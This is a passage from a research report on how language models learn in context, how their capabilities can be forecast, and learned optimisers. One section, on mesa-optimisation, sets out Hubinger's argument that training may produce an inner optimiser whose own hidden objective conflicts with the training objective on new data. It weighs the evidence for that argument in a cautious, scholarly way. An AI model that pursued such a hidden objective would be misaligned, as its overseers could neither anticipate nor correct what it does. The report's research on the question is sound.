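then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The block gives exactly the same output without the examples and with changed weights as it gives with the examples and its real weights. Adding the examples token by token produces a series of such changes, which one can write as steps of gradient descent.

The identity doesn't distinguish a network that learns from one that doesn't, because it holds for every prompt and even for a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never performs the weight update, and that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitable loss. They recover an ordinary learning objective, the squared error, only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, and call this an existence proof. Their experiments are more relevant because they compare the implied updates with real fine-tuning, but these too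 use linear functions.

A direct test on a pretrained language model gave evidence against the proposal. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) started from ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. In one version, they replaced the labels with different strings according to a fixed rule. In the other, they kept the labels and applied a fixed transformation to the review, including words like "Review" and "Sentiment". The two versions are about equally hard for a learner with no prior knowledge, since both require finding a regular link between unfamiliar strings.

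Given enough examples, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights scored above 80% on average when the labels were altered. When the reviews were altered, it never did better than guessing, even with examples filling its whole context. A logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, did learn a little from the same examples, scoring about 50%, where guessing gives 41%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model combines tasks it already knows rather than running a learned learning algorithm. When the labels are altered, it can classify the review as usual and then translate its answer into the new labels. This is close to Hahn and Goyal's theory, and it explains why the model fails when the review text itself is transformed. The experiment seems to rule out a general-purpose learner that works on raw tokens. It is weaker evidence against a learner that fits a rule to the meanings the model has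 extracted from the text, because the transformation destroys those meanings before any fitting could start. Li and colleagues concede that nobody knows in advance which learning algorithm to look for.

### Tasks as vectors

If a model combines tasks it knows, it has to represent somewhere which task the prompt calls for. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues independently found that it can do so in a single vector, which Hendel's group called a task vector and Todd's group a function vector. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to find the attention heads that carry this vector. Researchers first record a head's average output over many few-shot prompts for one task, such as matching countries with their capitals. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that countries appear next to the wrong capitals.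 They replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The heads that raise it most are function-vector heads. Adding their output to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of each kind barely overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But heads that scored high as one kind tended to score fairly high as the other, so removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. To correct for this, they removed heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing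 function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

Most of the apparent conflict with Olsson's group comes from how in-context learning is measured. When Yin and Steinhardt measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. So induction heads contribute a lot to in-context learning in the broad sense, but in larger models they contribute rather little to the narrow kind that surprised people in GPT-3.

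Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that researchers deepen during training by copying layers, and models that run the same layers several times. In these models too, function-vector heads appeared later than induction heads.

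A function vector makes a model only partly readable. Researchers know where the model holds the task and can transplant it, but they can't read the rule from the vector's numbers or learn from the vector how the model worked out the task from the examples.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Early experiments on this question changed only the prompts. Min and colleagues (2022) shuffled the labels in the examples at random and found that accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the model only uses examples to recognise a familiar task. Li's experiment with altered labels suggests that the model can also learn a new task from examples, since it improved with more of them on a task that is very unlikely to have occurred in training. Pan and colleagues (2023) treated recognising a task and learning a new one as two parts of in-context learning, and separated them by replacing or scrambling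 the labels.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, searched six models of 3 to 34 billion weights for the parts that carry out task recognition and task learning. Following Pan's group, they define task recognition as working out which labels are possible (say, "positive" and "negative"), which is narrower than this report's definition. They define task learning as matching the right label to the text.

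Every token in a model's vocabulary has an output vector u, and the model scores a token by multiplying u with the final activations. The vectors of the possible labels span a small subspace. If a is a head's output and Pa the part of it that lies in this subspace, the recognition score is the length ‖Pa‖. The learning score is the average, over the wrong labels, of

a · (u_correct − u_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

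A head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards answering with some label, while one with a high learning score pushes it towards the correct label and away from the others. The researchers then removed heads of each kind and found that they could disrupt either component while leaving the other largely intact.

Induction heads were mostly recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for recognition but only in the top 50% for learning. This makes sense for a classification prompt, where an induction head at the last colon attends to all the labels that followed earlier colons, right and wrong. Yin and Steinhardt found that the top induction heads and the top function-vector heads were mostly distinct and that only their scores were correlated. Yang and colleagues describe that result as a strong overlap and say their own finding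 agrees with it, so the relation between the three kinds of head remains unclear.

The evidence favours a mixed view, in which pretrained models recognise a great deal and also learn new links between texts and labels. But the new links that researchers have tested mostly relabel categories the model already knew, and Li's altered reviews suggest that this modest kind of learning has a limit.

### The same training, different mechanisms

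Small networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can choose which patterns the network can learn to recognise. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, every training sequence comes from one of K random processes, each with its own probabilities for which of ten symbols comes next, given the current one. A two-layer transformer can predict well either by identifying the process and recalling its probabilities, or by counting what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. Only counting works for a process that wasn't in the training set.

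The researchers traced both counting and recall through the network. Counting uses an induction head that averages over all the earlier matches. For recall, the second attention layer averages information from across the whole sequence into a task vector, and the last MLP combines this with the current symbol to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from a sequence of process B into a sequence of process A, the network predicted as if the sequence came from B. So task vectors and induction heads can be alternative solutions to the same problem, though they are hard to separate in language models.

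With fewer than about 94 processes, the network memorised, and with more it formed an induction head. Up to an estimated 7,000 processes, it would still memorise eventually, much as in-context learning faded in the experiments by Singh's group. At the 94-process threshold, the researchers trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting point. Some formed the induction head early and others never did, depending on which mechanism developed first. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the process, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold.

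This is stronger support for the claim about legibility than anything in the first half of this section. The objective, data and architecture were the same, yet they didn't determine how the network would learn from its input. Even someone who had read the complete training code would have had to look inside a given network to know which mechanism it had. Behaviour isn't a safe guide either. The researchers show that in some architectures the task-vector machinery can also learn to handle new processes as well as an induction head does.

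### What remains unread in frontier models

The largest model these groups analyzed has 34 billion weights, about a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Their tests mostly call for a single label or a short answer. None of the groups has explained how GPT-3 solved its word puzzles, or traced how a current frontier model picks up a task from a long document or works through intermediate steps.

By mid-2024, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying newer tools called sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and some have a recognisable meaning. Barez and colleagues list several weaknesses of the method, including that a different random seed can produce different features. They also warn that a partial explanation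 may create false confidence. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and think it may widen as models grow.

The kind of explanation available also varies with model size. Researchers have an account of every weight in a two-layer network. For models with a few billion weights, they have lists of the attention heads that matter and a rough description of what each one does. For the largest models, they mainly have observations of behaviour.

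### Mesa-optimisation

AI safety researchers care about this because a hidden learning procedure might have a hidden aim. Hubinger and colleagues made the argument in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is an optimiser that searches for weights with a low loss. If the task is hard enough, the best weights it finds may themselves implement an optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*. This inner optimiser searches for outputs or plans that score well on its own objective. Training selects only for low loss on the training data, so it doesn't rule out any inner objective that leads to good outputs there. On other data the two objectives could conflict, and the system might then skilfully pursue the wrong one. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception.

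In-context learning looks like a candidate for mesa-optimisation, because something inside the model keeps improving after training has stopped. Safety researchers argued over this in 2020, with GPT-3 and DeepMind's button-pressing networks in mind. Much of the disagreement was over what "mesa-optimiser" means. If it means any system that gets better at a task with its weights frozen, then GPT-3 qualifies, and so will any capable system that has to respond to new information. If a mesa-optimiser must carry out an internal search guided by an objective, then improvement alone is hardly evidence of one, since a good predictor improves without searching, as the ideal predictor for the two coins does by keeping a running count of the flips.

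A general method for finding patterns isn't an aim, though one could reply that the difference is a matter of degree. Imagine a predictor trained on weather records. If rain tends to last, it learns to predict rain after rain. If the length of wet spells varies from place to place, it has to estimate that length from recent days. If the patterns themselves keep changing, it needs something close to a general method for finding them. It is plausible that at some point the general method becomes easier to learn than all the special cases.

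The mechanisms that researchers have found so far fit the weaker reading. An induction head compares tokens and copies one, without weighing alternatives or maximising a score. A task vector controls what the model does next, which is a little like a goal, but the prompt sets it and it disappears with the prompt. The gradient-descent account comes closest to the stronger reading, because a network that worked this way would be reducing an inner loss. In the toy case, though, that loss is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, so the user supplies the inner objective. Li's results also count against the simple version of this account in a real language model.

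In-context learning shows that training can produce a learning procedure nobody wrote, which is one step of Hubinger's argument. It doesn't show that such a procedure has its own objective, or that this objective would conflict with the training objective. The lack of evidence for either is only weakly reassuring, because researchers have interpreted so little of any large model. Olsson and colleagues take a similar position, calling in-context learning an obvious future mechanism for hidden optimisation, "whether or not it does so today".

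### Grown more than built

Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that such systems are grown more than they are built. The evidence supports this as a description of where the learning procedure comes from. Nobody put induction heads or task vectors into any of these models, and at the threshold between memorising and counting, chance determined which of the two a network learned.

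The experiments don't support two general claims that people also use the phrase to make: that developers can't influence what grows, and that they can't hope to understand it. Olsson's group got induction behaviour in one-layer models by blending neighbouring keys, a change they chose because they understood the mechanism. Muşat's two-layer network grew its induction head through ordinary training, and its weights can now be read from end to end. Large models are harder to read because of their size and the number of mechanisms that work in them at once, and a designed system of that complexity might be hard to read too.

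## Measurements across model sizes: whether such capabilities can be forecast

Interpretability researchers can only study models that have already been trained, while forecasters have to make predictions before then, usually from smaller models. They might try to forecast a future model's loss, its score on a capability that already has a name and a test (such as three-digit addition), or a capability that nobody has yet thought of testing. Their chances of success depend on which of these they attempt. In-context learning was in the third group before researchers named it, so its history matters most for forecasts of that kind. Nearly all the measurements, however, concern loss and named capabilities.

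### The loss

Developers can forecast the loss well. Power laws like the one Kaplan's group fitted hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei and colleagues note. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain that a developer can therefore work out in advance how much data and computing power a given loss will take, and decide whether it is worth the money. OpenAI reported that it could anticipate GPT-4's performance with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but did not disclose the method, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Developers still use fitted curves to plan pre-training, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

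These forecasts assume that the developer keeps the same kind of data, architecture and training method, and enlarges everything in proportion. Under those conditions, developers can forecast the loss of a model far larger than any they have trained.

But researchers can't predict individual abilities from a model's average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of the text, so a model's performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes.

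### Sudden rises in named capabilities

Addition is the standard example of an abrupt improvement with model size. The GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights all got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-weight model got 8%, and the 175-billion-weight model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues give two more cases from 2021. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion weights, but 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

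Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and noted the size at which each ability first rose above chance.

| Ability | Model family | Weights, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying comments as toxic | Gopher | 7.1 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 |
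| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 |

The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues point to 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored near chance, while a version of Google's PaLM with only 62 billion did better than chance. They suspect that better training data and some differences in architecture explain this, but nobody had run the experiments to find out.

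WiC also shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure. When GPT-3 scored no better than chance, Brown's group suspected its left-to-right architecture or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model that also reads left to right, later scored well above chance.

The effects of planned techniques were no easier to forecast. In 2021 Google researchers fine-tuned models on tasks phrased as instructions, with the stated aim of making them better at new tasks. This made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. (Other researchers soon got the benefit from an 11-billion-weight model with a different architecture.) Although the Google researchers were training for this effect, a test on small models would have led them to give up. So the fourth premise seems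 to be wrong that forecasts fail because a capability is unplanned.

In the GPT-3 paper, the average few-shot score rose smoothly with model size, while scores on particular tasks, such as addition, jumped. In-context learning as a whole is therefore not a good example of a sudden rise. Wei and colleagues note that some famous few-shot results, including GPT-3's record on TriviaQA, follow smooth, predictable curves and so may not be emergent by their definition.

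### Ten correct tokens

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

P(whole answer correct) ≈ p^L = 2^(−L × loss per token)

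with the loss in bits. The table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Probability of getting one token right | Loss per token, bits | Probability of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.29 | 0.0001 | 5.9 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next, as it would under a power law if each model were larger than the last by the same factor. But on a test of 100 questions, the first model will probably get none right, the second about one, and the next three 11, 35 and 60. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly between the second model and the third, even though the models improve steadily.

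Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't really independent, so they tested the idea on four GPT-3 models. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two solved examples in the prompt. The researchers first kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. Under this scoring, performance improved gradually with model size instead of sharply. They then went back to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

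The researchers couldn't run other companies' models, so they analyzed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two of its 39 preferred metrics. One requires the whole answer to match exactly. The other, used for multiple choice, gives full credit if the model puts the most probability on the right option and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities directly.

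Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump by changing how they scored the results. They trained transformers to label Omniglot characters, in a set-up inspired by Chan's. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for labelling several in a row correctly.

They claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have any. This was good news for forecasters, because they can extrapolate a smooth curve.

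### Thresholds and luck

One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also point out that the measures that matter for practice and policy may be discontinuous. They are right, but a discontinuous measure isn't necessarily unpredictable, because one can forecast a smooth quantity and then convert it to that measure.

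A better reply is that some jumps remain under smooth scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model did as well as a larger one once it had trained long enough to reach the same loss.

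On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token (about 3.2 bits), and then improved. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and found the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, had already improved somewhat before loss fell to the threshold, but they argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task.

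If this is right, a developer who knows the threshold for a task can forecast when a model will cross it, because the loss is predictable. But nobody can know the threshold until some model has crossed it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to that corpus and tokenizer.

Elhady and colleagues (2025) found a case where the loss did not show whether a model could still learn in context. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady's group took Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and trained it further on a new language such as Basque, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well. Yet the version with English improved by eight points on a set of multiple-choice questions between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. The researchers then gave both versions puzzles without words, such as picking the largest number from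 a list, which a model could solve only by working out the rule from examples. The version without English lost nearly all of its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, while the version with English kept more than 94%. The loss on Basque alone would not have revealed this difference. Singh's group similarly saw the loss keep falling while in-context learning faded.

Whether a network learns a task also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained many small transformers at each size, differing only in their random seeds, to count or to add, and tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had largely learned the task and one that had not. Depending on which seeds they chose, the researchers could draw a curve with a sudden jump or a smooth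 one from the same experiment. Berti and colleagues, describing this work, add that the share of successful networks rose gradually with size, and that the two groups stayed separate under smoother scoring.

A company trains its largest model once. Near the size at which a capability appears, a forecast should therefore be a probability, and the result of a single run gives little evidence of whether that probability was right.

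Other evidence suggests gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025) looked at twelve benchmarks across two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and, according to Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any benchmark. Pooling so many models could hide jumps that come at different sizes in different families, which weakens this evidence. On balance, scoring probably explains much of the suddenness in GPT-3's arithmetic, but not every threshold that researchers have found since.

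### Whether the list reduces to in-context learning

Most of the abilities on the 2022 list appeared in few-shot prompts, so Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the list describes many abilities or only one. According to a summary by Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effects of examples in the prompt, training on instructions and writing out intermediate steps. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The two exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which a model can answer from memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities depend on in-context learning, and that training on instructions does not add real reasoning.

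If so, there would be only one ability to forecast, rather than dozens that appear without warning, and in GPT-3 that ability grew steadily with model size on average.

Berti and colleagues object that the models are out of date, and that later ones such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 score far higher on mathematics and science. This objection is weak because the later models had further training by reinforcement learning, so their scores don't show where the abilities of the 2023 models came from.

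A more serious problem is that examples may teach a rule, but they also show what kind of answer the tester wants, so a model that fails without them may simply not have understood the request. The reduction also leaves out what changes between sizes. The 6-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight models get the same kind of prompt with solved additions, but only the larger one can add. In-context learning may be necessary for both the prompt and the score to make sense, but the model also needs something else, such as a skill that the examples call on. Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, nobody could use it to predict which tasks a larger model will manage.

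### Predicting a capability from weaker models

The models in this dispute are now historical, and since about 2024 much of the research has turned to predicting the jumps.

Snell and colleagues try to predict when a better model will start to succeed at a task, using only models that score at chance on it. Their four-step method uses fine-tuning to get a signal from models that otherwise give none.

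1. Take a series of snapshots from the training of one model, each with a lower loss than the last.
2. Fine-tune each snapshot on the task with varying amounts of data, and measure the scores. With more data, the scores start to rise at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model.
3. Describe each curve by its turning point E. The score is A · max(E − loss, 0) + B, so it stays flat at B until the loss falls below E.
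4. Fit the way E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D, using E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C, and extend the fit down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

The last step is to forecast when a model will be able to do the task from a prompt alone. On four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of loss (about 0.14 bits) of the real one. In the best cases, the forecast needed only models with a quarter of the training computation.

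These forecasts were made after other models had already passed all four benchmarks. They also extrapolated by only a factor of four, while GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Nobody has shown that the method works over an increase that large.

Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hu and colleagues that runs a small model on the same problem repeatedly until it succeeds. In the ten-token example, the weakest model gets a whole answer right about once in 7,500 attempts, so 100,000 attempts would yield around 13 successes, enough for a rough estimate of its success rate. Hu's group tested models of up to 2.4 billion weights. Chen and colleagues (2024) forecast loss from computing power and then score from loss, with errors within 5% and 10% for models of 7 and 13 billion weights, respectively.

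Gu and colleagues (2025) made a finer forecast, about which facts a model will learn. In their account, a model with limited capacity spends it where it lowers the loss most, and ignores facts that appear too rarely to be worth the space. The frequency a fact needs is proportional to

M^−(α+1)

where M is the size of the model and α is the exponent in the scaling law for ordinary web text. Doubling the model therefore more than halves the frequency required. According to Berti and colleagues, this held for invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia, in several families of open models. It is a rare case in which theory, the composition of the data and measurements together give a forecast of a sharp threshold.

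Multiple-choice scores are surprisingly hard to forecast, and a later paper by Schaeffer's group traced the difficulty to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 where a smaller one gave it 0.2, but also raises the probability of one wrong option from 0.1 to 0.4. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of every option.

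As of early 2026, nobody had solved the general problem of forecasting task performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that task accuracy follows simple power laws when researchers control the training conditions, but describes forecasts of task performance as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. Its review of earlier work also warns that scores can look more predictable when developers train their models on the target tasks, which confuses general progress with test preparation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted formulas with a trained network because tasks scale in such different ways, but still describes reliable prediction of task performance as an open challenge.

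People can forecast the level of a named capability a short way ahead if they have a test for it, a series of weaker models trained in a similar way, and some signal from those models. Their forecasts are much less accurate across a large gap in size or after a change in training.

### How human forecasters have done

Most people who forecast AI progress can't run such experiments. They rely on published scores and general trends, so their track record is a separate kind of evidence.

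In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on these questions, which covered AI and several other subjects. Both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks for mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026).

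Forecasters in AI Digest's survey for 2025 underestimated progress on some benchmarks and overestimated it on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the view that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose faster than the combined forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks the project's staff among the 413 participants. Three who placed in the top tenth still expected too much progress on some benchmarks. One, who came tenth overall, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and the other two overestimated progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks.

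The forecasts for 2026 are still unresolved. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The groups agreed much less about when AI would reach eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

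A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, the typical forecast was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% by 2030. Some forecaster may well prove right about each benchmark without anyone having known beforehand whom to believe.

This record is evidence against both the claim that named capabilities cannot be forecast and the claim that anyone forecasts them well. On the three academic benchmarks, forecasters predicted the direction of change correctly but underestimated its size, a bias they could in principle correct. The results for 2025 suggest that raising every forecast would make some of them too high.

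### Capabilities nobody has named

All of these methods start from a test. Snell's group needed fine-tuning examples for the task, Hu's group needed a way to recognise a correct answer, and the institute needed a question for its panel. None of the methods can identify a capability that nobody has thought to test for.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a model's users and even its makers may be unaware of most of its capabilities, because an ability stays hidden until somebody supplies an input that calls for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything, so the game gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to recommend items to people, a job for which engineers normally build dedicated systems. They were surprised that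 larger models did this increasingly well with very little data.

Sometimes a forecast fails because it leaves out a technique. Having a model write out intermediate steps helps with mathematical word problems, but Wei and colleagues report that for LaMDA it beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion weights. Anyone who tried it on a small model would have dropped it. To forecast its value, someone would have had to invent the technique and then keep testing it despite a series of bad results.

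There were grounds to anticipate in-context learning before GPT-3. Radford's group had argued that inferring tasks would help a model predict web text, and Kaplan's curves of loss by token position gave an early sign of the ability without testing any particular task. Researchers could look for other capabilities in the same way, by asking which ones would lower the loss on the training data and then fine-tuning weak models to check for traces of them.

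The usual forecasting methods apply to a capability only once someone has thought of it. Nobody can say what share of capabilities people think of in advance, because that would require a list of everything the models can do, and no such list exists even for GPT-3. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion about forecasting, which is that nobody can produce a complete list of what a future model will be able to do. This would be just as true if the model's developers had planned every capability they knew about.

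## Systems that discover learning methods or do research: which parts were designed and which emerged

Researchers have wanted for decades to build systems that improve the methods of machine learning. Some groups have built systems that search for better learning algorithms, and others have used language models as programmers and researchers. If the argument's conclusion about automation is right, the designed searches should do worse than general training. In practice, all of these systems are partly designed. People set an objective, a space of possible answers and a way to score them, and training or search supplies the rest. The systems vary widely in how much people designed and in their results.

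### Learning to optimise

An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. The simplest, gradient descent, uses only the current gradient. Adam, a hand-designed rule that became the usual choice, also keeps running averages of past gradients. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the formula with a neural network U, which takes in the gradient g and has weights θ of its own:

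φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ, …; θ)

Here φ stands for the weights of the model being trained. VeLO learns the rule for updating these weights, whereas MAML learned only their starting values.

People designed much of the learned optimizer. For each block of weights in the model being trained, an LSTM reads summary statistics, such as the running average of the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. The LSTM's output sets the weights of an MLP with four hidden units per layer, which computes the change to each weight in the block. Metz and colleagues also had to make the training tasks, because nobody had a large collection of them. They generated each task by randomly choosing components such as a type of network, a dataset and a loss function. They also chose the objective, the training loss at the end of a run.

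The outer loop then searched for a good θ by shifting it slightly at random, training models to completion with the shifted versions, and moving θ towards the versions that produced lower final losses. This took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips.

VeLO trained models faster than Adam on all 83 small test tasks, even though the researchers tuned Adam's step size for each task and tuned nothing for VeLO. On about half the tasks, it was more than four times as fast. It fell behind on models of more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. All these cases were unlike the tasks VeLO had trained on.

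VeLO increases the step size quickly at the start of training and shrinks it slowly afterwards, as practitioners usually program optimisers to do. Metz and colleagues programmed neither behaviour, although they did give the network an input indicating how far training had progressed. They describe learned optimisers as often "even more inscrutable" than hand-designed ones, and they had to study VeLO by watching what it did. Like Hochreiter's network, VeLO was designed to be a learner, but its learning rule is not readable.

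The claims about VeLO's performance did not hold up well either. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO on four larger workloads with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings. The table gives the training loss after a fixed number of steps for VeLO and two of those optimisers.

| Optimiser | Criteo (advert clicks) | FastMRI (medical scans) | ImageNet (photographs) | OGBG (molecules) |
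|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.1225 | 0.2702 | 0.0470 | 0.0165 |
| NAdamW | 0.1220 | 0.2750 | 0.0470 | 0.0197 |
| VeLO | 0.1229 | 0.2804 | 0.1046 | 0.0153 |

VeLO was best only on the molecules, though it had the lowest loss on held-out data on ImageNet. It also needed a kind of tuning after all, because the user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last. VeLO reached the target in time on Criteo only when Rezk's group set the expected run length to three quarters of the time allowed, and on OGBG only when they set it to the full time.

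Later work had more success with more design and less search. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, estimate that training VeLO took roughly ten times as much computation as training GPT-3. They trained their own optimiser in 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor, using four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. That is several hundred thousand times fewer chip-hours than VeLO used, though the chips differ. To make this work, they removed some decisions from the search. The user of Celo2 sets the step size and its schedule, a fixed formula rescales every update to a standard size, and another fixed operation comes from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. Celo2 trained a language model of 1.3 billion weights without trouble and did better than a tuned version of Adam, while VeLO failed on the same model.

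In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), hand-designed optimisers supervise the learned one during meta-training, which adds another human contribution. The paper reports that Celo2 trained this way beats well-tuned AdamW on every task tried and is competitive with Muon on language modelling. These are the developers' own tests, and after VeLO some caution seems right. Moudgil and colleagues themselves write that learned optimisers have had little practical use so far.

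### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind has had more success with reinforcement learning. *disco rl*, the project page for a *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), describes a search for the rule by which an agent learns from reward. The search has two layers. A set of agents learns to play games, and a *meta-network* determines how those agents learn.

1. The researchers create a large population of agents, each in its own environment, such as an Atari game. Each agent has a network that chooses actions and also makes some predictions. Normally a designer decides what the predictions are about, for instance the score that will follow an action. Here the agents also make predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
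2. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards, and computes a loss. The agent changes its own weights to lower that loss. Since the meta-network starts with random weights, its first losses are useless as guides.
3. Once the agents have learned for a while, the researchers estimate how well they play. From this they calculate a *meta-gradient*, which gives the direction in which to change the meta-network so that agents who learn from it will play better.
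4. They adjust the meta-network in that direction and go back to the agents. At the end, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in environments that it has never met.

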